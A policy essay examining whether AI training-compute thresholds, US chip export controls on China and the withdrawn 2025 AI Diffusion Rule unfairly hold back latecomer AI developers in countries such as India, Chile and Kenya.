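These figures leave out the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Sarvam used all three, and the EU counts them. But they would have to use more than twelve times as much compute as pre-training for Sarvam 105B to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The company released improved weights in November 2026, and Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* still lists 12 trillion tokens for pre-training.

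None of these models comes near the training-compute threshold for frontier AI duties. However, both Sarvam models exceed the lower European threshold, and anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Europe therefore probably already regulates an Indian developer, though only with the lighter duties.

Sarvam's next model could change this. In July 2026 the company promised a model with more than a trillion parameters within six months, Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. If about a tenth of a trillion parameters were active, the same share as in Sarvam 105B, training on 12 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, and training on 17 trillion would take 10²⁵. A smaller active share would keep the model well below the 10²⁵ threshold. Even the larger run would use only a tenth of the compute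 that triggers the American laws.

### Who is above the lines

When the guidelines appeared, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the lower European threshold, with another 126 that might qualify.

Counts of models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold are less reliable because many companies don't publish their training compute. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of more than 30 models. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

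Neither figure comes with a breakdown by country. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of developers facing the EU's rules. The first four are American and Mistral is French. Enforcement has also begun with the leading companies. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. At present, the higher thresholds mostly burden the companies that they should protect according to the ladder-pulling objection.

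### A fixed line and a growing developer

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the threshold will stay fixed while latecomers train larger models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that only two models had passed 10²³ operations in 2017 and that more than 200 had by the time it was published. That level marked the extreme frontier in 2017, but Sarvam's smaller model now exceeds it.

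If a developer multiplies its training compute by the same factor *g* every year, it reaches a fixed line after

years = ln(line ÷ present compute) ÷ ln(*g*)

If training compute quadrupled every year, a developer starting at the level of Sarvam 105B would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 1.9 years and 10²⁶ in 3.5 years. A developer starting at the level of Latam-GPT's added training would take 3.2 and 4.8 years. The hypothetical Brazilian or Mexican project would reach the upper European threshold in under eleven months.

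The compute used to train notable models roughly quadrupled each year between 2010 and 2024. A latecomer that kept pace could therefore stay exactly as far behind the leaders as it is today and still come under the heavier duties within two years. If the threshold also rose, by a factor *r* each year, the divisor would be ln(*g* ÷ *r*). If the threshold doubled every year, the developer of Sarvam 105B would reach it in 3.8 years instead of 1.9. If it quadrupled every year, the developer would never reach it without gaining on the leaders.

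The cost of reaching the threshold also matters because it shows what kind of developer will face the duties. Florez estimated that training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on two trillion tokens would use 8.4 × 10²³ operations and cost $1.2 million. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. His timetable would require the chips to run close to their theoretical maximum, so the actual cost might be two or three times higher, but a medium-sized company or a public consortium could still pay it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, for roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

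American and European rules differ most on revenue. A start-up that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model but had revenue under $500 million would have few duties in California and New York beyond transparency reports. The European threshold has no revenue test. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model above 10²⁶ only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, so later developers would have been exempt as prices fell.

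The obvious remedy is to raise the European threshold, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. France and Germany pressed for an increase to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI safety advocate, also supported a revision. A higher threshold would help an Indian developer as much as a French one, but the Indian government has no part in the EU's discussions.

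However, a regulator worried about one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would have reason to lower the threshold over time if training methods kept improving. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that improved algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations 1.9 years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes nearly 6 × 10²⁵ today.

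Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to detect new and unexpected abilities should rise with the compute used to train the largest models, which leaves latecomers exempt until they catch up. If the aim is to stop anyone from developing a known dangerous ability unsupervised, the threshold should fall as training methods improve, and it will cover more latecomers every year. The ladder-pulling objection is much stronger against a falling threshold. Some researchers have proposed adjusting thresholds for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they have no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

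A defender could reply that the leaders' experience should eventually lead to looser rules for latecomers. If models of a certain size prove safe, or people develop good defences against their misuse, regulators can raise or abolish the threshold. That would be a fair reason to regulate the leaders first. But the latecomers would be relying on future regulators to relax the rules, as non-nuclear states relied on Article VI of the NPT.

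### Adapting other people's models

Most developers in poorer countries will never train a large model from scratch, so the rules for adapting one may matter more to them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) noted that few current modifications reach that level.

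The one-third test can be generous to developers who adapt an existing model. The Latin American team behind Latam-GPT trained Llama 3.1 70B further using 1.26 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the original model's training compute. A third would have been 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

The test is much stricter if the original model's developer kept its training compute secret and nobody can estimate it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the limit for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model then becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP. Latam-GPT would have used nearly four times that limit. A team in Santiago or Nairobi could therefore take on European duties because an American or Chinese company had not disclosed its model's training compute. A large partnership would also have to settle who is responsible, because the consortium itself may count as the provider, according to Freshfields.

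New York clearly exempts those who use or host other people's models, but the list of exempt activities from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine does not mention retraining a model. A developer that adapted an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would want legal advice, which would add to its costs.

Thresholds could also reduce the supply of models to adapt. Sarvam relied on that supply too, building its 2025 model Sarvam-M from a Mistral base model, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025). At Florez's prices, the compute that Latam-GPT inherited from Meta would have cost about $9 million, against $360,000 for the team's own training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for some requirements, because others can train them further and nobody can recall them. This is a serious safety argument,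 but if such a rule led Meta or Mistral to keep their models private, developers in Chile and India would lose far more than they now lose from any threshold.

Vladimir Araujo's tests in *Local Knowledge at a Price* suggest how much the choice of base model matters. On a Spanish-language reasoning test, Latam-GPT scored 45.8, while the Llama model it was built from scored 61.5. Latam-GPT did slightly better than Llama on questions about Latin American culture, with 39.5% against 37.6%. Google's Gemma 4, a newer open model less than half the size, scored 82.9 on reasoning and 31.3% on culture. Araujo concluded that Latam-GPT's lasting contribution may be its regional data, which could improve any model. If so, a developer in the region gains more from continued access to the best open models than from freedom to train a large one of its own.

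Developers have continued to release open models since the European duties began in August 2025. Araujo cited a count of five powerful ones in one month of 2026. These releases are weak evidence about the effect of the upper compute threshold, because a developer can keep its open models below it and its largest models closed.

Compliance also takes staff and time. The industry has no standard method of counting training compute, so a developer near a threshold must keep records it can defend to a regulator. Above the upper European threshold, it must also pay for evaluations, which strain small budgets most. Fines under the AI Act as a whole range from €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover to €35 million or 7%, according to Reuters. The risk of such a fine may be enough to keep a small laboratory from releasing a model in Europe.

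### Narrow scope and a poor proxy

Defenders of compute thresholds say they are meant to apply narrowly. Training a frontier model is so expensive that compute also indicates who can afford to comply. Researchers put the cost of developing Google's Gemini Ultra at between $70 million and $290 million. A high threshold therefore lets regulators examine the few richest developers and leave universities, small companies and individual researchers alone. The models from India and Latin America have so far fallen below such thresholds.

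The defence works only if models below the line really are less dangerous, and compute is an unreliable guide to that. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, while using far less compute. The gap between Sarvam 105B and the upper European line falls within that range. By the company's own figures, Sarvam 105B slightly outscores DeepSeek's R1 on a competition mathematics test, 88.3 to 87.5, although DeepSeek used more than four times as much compute to train R1's base model. Compute still makes some difference, since Sarvam 105B scores well below R1 on a test of practical programming, 45.0 to 57.6.

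Specialised models further weaken the link between training compute and danger. Researchers who used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for poisons got tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, and such tools need little compute by frontier standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A well-funded university in a middle-income country could reach that. Applying the same reasoning to general-purpose models leads to much lower limits, which some draft treaties propose.

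Latecomers might not be better off under a rule based on what a model can do, even though testing for that would measure danger more directly than training compute does. A developer can work out its training compute on a spreadsheet before spending any money, and so know which duties will apply. It learns a model's abilities only after paying to train it, and thorough tests need specialists whom a small laboratory may struggle to hire. For a developer far below 10²⁵ FLOP, a crude compute threshold may be the cheapest rule to comply with.

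## United States chip controls on China since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has blocked or limited sales of its best AI chips to China. Unlike training-compute thresholds, these rules keep hardware from the developers of one country. China has had the engineers and the money to catch up, so the four years since are the best available test of whether compute controls keep today's leaders ahead.

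The United States fairly clearly intended the controls to preserve its technological lead. Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The government justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that China could use the chips to develop weapons and break codes. What the controls achieved remains unclear.

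### From the first ban to the rental rule

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both a limit on how fast it calculates and a limit on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The Commerce Department would normally refuse the licence. This stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips.

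In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped its test of how fast chips connect to each other and judged them by processing power, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory, which is better suited to running models than training them. In December 2024 the department extended its restrictions to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, more chipmaking tools and about 140 companies.

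President Trump's administration tightened the rules and then relaxed them. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but that summer it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case in January 2026. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell chips.

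Chinese companies that could not legally buy Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to end this with a rule that it described as bringing controls on remote access into line with controls on shipments (BIS, 2026).

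The rule restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026). A data-centre owner in Kuala Lumpur may therefore need a licence that an American competitor in the same city does not.

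According to press reports summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Beijing has also been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia said on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China. Friedrich List recommended this kind of protection, and the American controls had already given Chinese chipmakers some of it.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The average gap is seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap reached fourteen months because no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. American developers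 built every model that led the index from 2023 to December 2025, when the data end.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter gap using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

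The gap is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI study by Barry, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven on longer simulated attacks.

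These figures differ partly because of when the researchers measured. A lag grows daily until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although neither model had changed. Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was 52 days. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average over three years, including the long wait for a model that matched GPT-4. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months.

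Comparing open with closed models gives similar results to comparing China with the United States, though the two comparisons are not quite the same. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed.

The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 standard tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure general ability better. All these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models.

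When the leader speeds up, a follower must speed up too to stay the same number of months behind, and the gap in ability still grows. The American record on the ECI rose from about 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 147 with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, or 0.84 points a month. It reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a rise of about 1.4 points a month since o3. A seven-month lag equalled about six points at the earlier pace and about ten at the later one.

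### Signs of a shortage

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares do not measure the effect of the controls, because American companies have more revenue and might have bought most of the chips anyway. The shares are also based on where chips are located, so a Malaysian data centre serving Chinese customers does not add to China's share.

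Chinese chip production is better evidence, since the country has plenty of willing buyers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is weaker. They expected Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its main ways of expanding. Epoch AI also described the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

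Satellite images also suggest that China lags in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expected it to remain far behind until at least 2028. A shortage of electricity is unlikely to explain the gap, because China has been building power plants so fast that Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, treat power as its main strength in the AI race.

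Chinese developers have complained of shortages of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Demand for a successful product can overwhelm any company, so this is weaker evidence of a shortage than Liang's complaint.

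### How Chinese developers kept going

Some Chinese companies bought chips before the United States restricted them. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, owned about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. Stockpiles delay the effect of a ban, but they lose value as newer chips appear.

Renting computing power abroad was legal, and China did so on a very large scale. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported an estimate that China's rented foreign computing power equalled a million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came three weeks before the United States restricted such rentals. Parekh cites a report by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, which were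 vital to training Kimi K3. Others obtained smuggled chips through intermediaries, until the United States cracked down about a year before it restricted rentals.

Developers also did more with the computing power they had. The data behind Epoch AI's comparison include estimates of training compute, and the difference between the countries is striking:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
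|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3, which used almost ninety times as much training compute. The comparison favors R1, because DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length before answering and the version of Grok 3 in the table did not. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Even so, the Chinese models in the table used less compute than GPT-4 did two or three years earlier, and scored much higher.

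Part of this efficiency may have come from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves some of the work of discovering how to produce them. Chip controls do not prevent this. Parekh reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026 and now serve weaker answers to accounts they suspect of it. Distillation is more useful for following the leading developers than for overtaking them, because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

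### A gap with two explanations

None of this establishes how much the controls slowed China. Their effect on the gap is:

effect = observed gap − gap there would have been without controls

The steady seven-month gap does not show how much the controls slowed Chinese developers, because no one knows what the gap would have been without them. If Chinese developers would have trailed by seven months anyway, the controls had no effect on the gap. If they would have drawn level, the controls set them back seven months. If they would have been five months ahead, the controls set them back twelve.

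Comparing the gap before and after the controls would help, but the ECI data begin in January 2023, three months after the first rule. The effect should also have arrived slowly, because of the stockpiles, the H800 and the time it takes to build data centres.

Neither China's continued progress nor the persistent American lead shows whether the controls worked. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute will not pause AI development, because data and algorithms continue to improve. The American lead could persist without the controls, because a developer that learns from the leaders' papers and outputs will trail them by however long the copying takes, regardless of how many chips it has.

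Comparisons with developers that face no chip controls suggest that other factors matter a great deal. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. France's Mistral also had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Its Medium 3 model scored 135 on the ECI in May 2025, compared with 139 for an Alibaba model released the month before, though the margins of error overlap. These cases show that being allowed to buy chips is not enough to reach the frontier, but they don't show how Moonshot or Alibaba would have done with more chips.

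Better evidence would come from differences within China. If chips are the main constraint, developers that relied on foreign data centres should lose ground after the rental rule, while those with large supplies of their own should not. The gap should also be widest in work that uses the most computing power. AISI found a longer lag on long attacks than on short tasks, which fits this, but one model is too little evidence. Prices would also help, because if Chinese companies pay far more than others for an hour on the same chip, the controls are making computing power scarce for them, and if they pay about the same, the controls are probably having little effect.

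The effect of the chip controls will be hard to isolate because the crackdown on distillation, the rental rule, Nvidia's withdrawal and Beijing's own import restrictions all came close together in late 2026. Parekh reports that in October, DeepSeek researchers expected the gap to widen from between three and six months to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Their estimate came before the rental rule and concerned distillation, which chip controls do not restrict. A nine-month gap in 2027 would therefore not be enough on its own to show that the controls had worked.

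The controls probably made computing power scarce in China and lengthened China's lag by an amount that nobody has measured. They did not stop China's advance, and they have not preserved the ranking of individual companies. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis scored it 55, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53, according to Willison. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

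A defender of the controls can answer that a delay of some months is useful. In an Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. If such an ability reaches the public six months later, software companies have six more months to prepare. This argument justifies slowing the spread of a dangerous ability, but chip controls also slow harmless work on the same hardware.

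### Countries without China's advantages

China is a very unusual late-developing country in AI. It had thousands of experienced AI engineers, rich technology companies and a chip industry, and its market was so valuable that Nvidia twice redesigned its products to keep selling there. No chipmaker would do that for a smaller market such as Kenya or Peru. A smaller country that lost access to American chips would also have no domestic supplier like Huawei, so the same rule could do it much more harm.

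Most countries need far fewer chips for their AI projects than it takes to train a frontier model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40% of that, it completes about 1.3 × 10²² in a year. The Indian model Sarvam 105B took roughly 7.4 × 10²³ operations to pre-train, which is about 700 H100s running for a month. A model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 95,000 H100s for the same period. A control that stopped only large purchases would not affect a project like Sarvam's, but one that required a licence for every chip might delay it for months.

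Money is often a tighter limit than export controls. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. Moonshot and Alibaba have large home markets that can supply this revenue, but a public laboratory in Nairobi has no such market, so it might never train a frontier model even if the United States abolished every export control.

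China's efficiency is also hard to copy. DeepSeek's published methods are free to anyone, but using them well takes engineers who have run large training projects and enough chips to risk expensive mistakes. Smaller countries also have a stake in the controls on China because they rely on open-weight models, and Chinese companies make many of the best ones.

The controls could increase or reduce that supply. Krywko suggests that releasing Kimi K3's parameters made practical sense for Moonshot because other organisations could then run the model on their own hardware. A chip shortage may have given Moonshot another reason to release the model. But if Moonshot can no longer rent enough chips to train a successor, developers in Chile or Kenya will have a weaker model to adapt because of a US rule aimed at China.

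## The 2025 plan to cap AI chips for most of the world

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States announced a plan to ration advanced AI chips to most of the world. Its earlier controls had focused on China. The new rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would also have capped what countries such as India, Brazil, Kenya and Poland could import. President Trump's administration abandoned it before companies had to comply, so nobody can measure its effects. But the text shows in unusual detail how the United States, the leading country in AI, planned to divide computing power among other countries.

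### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, but it exempted some buyers and limited others. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists 18 favoured allies: twelve countries in Western Europe, plus Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence. Officials would normally refuse applications to export chips to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran.

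The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), fell in between. Officials would normally approve sales to each of these countries until its imports for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million units of processing performance, and would refuse sales after that. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice as much. Chips imported before 2025 did not count toward the limit.

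A buyer's nationality mattered as well as its location. A Kenyan company opening a large data centre in France would still have needed a licence. The list of favoured countries included ten members of the European Union and left out seventeen, including Poland and the Baltic states. CSIS, a Washington think tank, inferred in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the United States wanted partners that would police re-exports as strictly as it did.

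### Small orders, approved companies and trained models

Two exemptions made the cap much looser. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could import chips totalling 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence. Companies could also apply to become approved operators, whose chips did not count against the national cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains.

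A company from the United States or a favoured ally needed only one approval to build data centres almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A company from a capped country had to apply separately for each country where it wanted to build. Its quota in each country would rise to about 5.1 billion units in 2027, more than six times the national cap. It also had to report its customers, stop relying on Chinese AI chips and meet strict security standards, and its government needed an arrangement with Washington. CSIS noted that big cloud companies from allied countries already routinely met many of the standards.

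The cap would therefore have most affected local companies that wanted more than a small order of chips and lacked American approval. A Malaysian ministry could have rented chips from Microsoft in Kuala Lumpur without using any of Malaysia's allocation, but chips bought by a Malaysian competitor to Microsoft would have counted against it.

The rule also controlled the trained parameters of closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. Officials would normally have refused to let companies based outside the favoured countries have them. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models no better than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen whenever somebody released a better open model. The best open models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months, so the control would now cover only the newest closed models.

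Approved operators also needed special permission to train such a model in a capped country, or to rent chips to a customer from one for that purpose. Of all the rule's provisions, this came closest to forbidding latecomers from catching up. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan again stated the purpose openly, saying in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule ensured that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

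The security reasons given in the same announcement were that more capable models could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance, and that hostile states were getting round the existing controls through other countries.

### How much is 790 million?

The rule's unit, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

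989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per H100

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

CSIS got almost the same answer, 49,901. The small-order exemption comes to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year.

India's government subsidises a public pool of chips. In January 2025 it announced a pool of 18,693, of which about 14,400 were H100s or the similar H200. By the end of the year, the pool had grown to about 38,000 chips of several kinds. In South Africa, the technology company Cassava announced a plan in March 2025 to install 3,000 Nvidia chips. By contrast, xAI said its Colossus data centre in Memphis had 100,000 H100s in 2024.

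| Chips | H100s or equivalent | Share of the national cap |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, one buyer for one year | 1,700 | 3% |
| Cassava's plan for South Africa | 3,000* | 6% |
| Chips used to train GPT-4 (25,000 A100s) | 7,900 | 16% |
| India's public pool, January 2025 (H100s and H200s only) | 14,400 | 29% |
| National cap for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 100% |
| Colossus in 2024 | 100,000 | 200% |
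| One approved foreign company in one country, 2027 | 320,000 | 640% |

*Assuming that each chip matches an H100.

One American company thus had twice as many chips in a single data centre as the rule would have let all unapproved buyers in India import over three years. India's public pool of chips was still below the cap, but it was growing fast, and private companies would have drawn on the same allocation.

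The cap looks more generous compared with the models developers in these countries were training. If H100s average 40% of their peak speed, 1,700 of them could repeat the main training run of India's Sarvam 105B in about two weeks. A country that put its whole allocation into one project could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Matching the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train xAI's Grok 3 would take nearly seven months and leave no chips for anything else. The cap would have left room for national models like Sarvam's but made it very hard to compete at the frontier without American approval.

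Under the cap, a country's allocation of computing power would stay the same until the end of 2027 while American data centres kept growing, so the country would fall further behind the United States. CSIS warned that the cap would also shrink as chips improved, from 50,000 H100s to about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, but the smaller number of chips would provide the same total computing power.

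### The case against the rule, and for it

The European Commission objected that selling chips to EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent the rule bitterly because they had strongly supported American security policy. CSIS thought Malaysia would lose most. Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were renting much of it.

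American companies objected too. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put the company over the 7% limit for a single country. CSIS also thought that capped countries might turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and build AI tools that did not depend on Washington. The rule never took effect, so it did not cause the lead that Chinese developers now have in open models.

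Defenders replied that the rule would hardly affect most countries. According to industry data that CSIS cited, more than three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the favoured countries. The rule would even have helped some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia, who already needed a licence for every purchase, by exempting small orders. CSIS was unpersuaded, writing that telling a country it would never have won anyway is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try".

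That is a good answer on fairness, but later events suggest the security worry was sound too. Chinese companies went on to rent computing power abroad on a huge scale, and a cap on every country in the middle group would have made this harder. The cap was also blunt, since the same formula would have limited a Peruvian university group and a company in Malaysia renting computing power to a Chinese one.

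The rule's critics also had good evidence that the United States meant to protect its lead in AI. Sullivan said the country had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", which is a different aim from keeping weapons away from terrorists. A government can have both aims, and the same licences would have served both.

### Withdrawal and what came next

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. This was a clear concession to the critics, although it came from a new administration criticising its predecessor.

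The Trump administration first tried promoting American AI exports. An executive order published in the Federal Register (2025) that July set up a programme to export "full-stack" packages, which combine American chips, models and applications. The order also aimed to "preserve and extend American leadership in AI". CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* reported that the Commerce Department later planned a menu of packages to promote to allies and partners. *Promoting the Stack*, from another think tank, IAPS, described the programme as in some ways an alternative to the withdrawn rule. It noted that the packages encourage a country that buys American hardware to run American models on it as well. A country could therefore have as many chips as it wanted and still be mainly a customer for American AI.

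Washington also bargained with individual governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each allotment equals about 133,000 H100s, while the withdrawn rule would have let an approved foreign company hold 100,000 by then. India later joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. Countries with money or strategic value did better from this bargaining than they would have under the cap, but small countries have little to offer.

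The rule formally ended in November 2026, through the same regulation that restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and required licences for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the choice of these five to a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rental restrictions cover any data centre in the world that provides Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or only about 760 H100s. The regulation also abolished the control on trained models.

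The new approach uses licences instead of national quotas and does not restrict most of the previously capped countries. But it favours American companies more openly. The 2025 rule offered its easiest approvals to companies from all the favoured allies, while the new exemption in the five countries covers only companies with an American parent. The US government can reasonably argue that American companies are easier for it to police.

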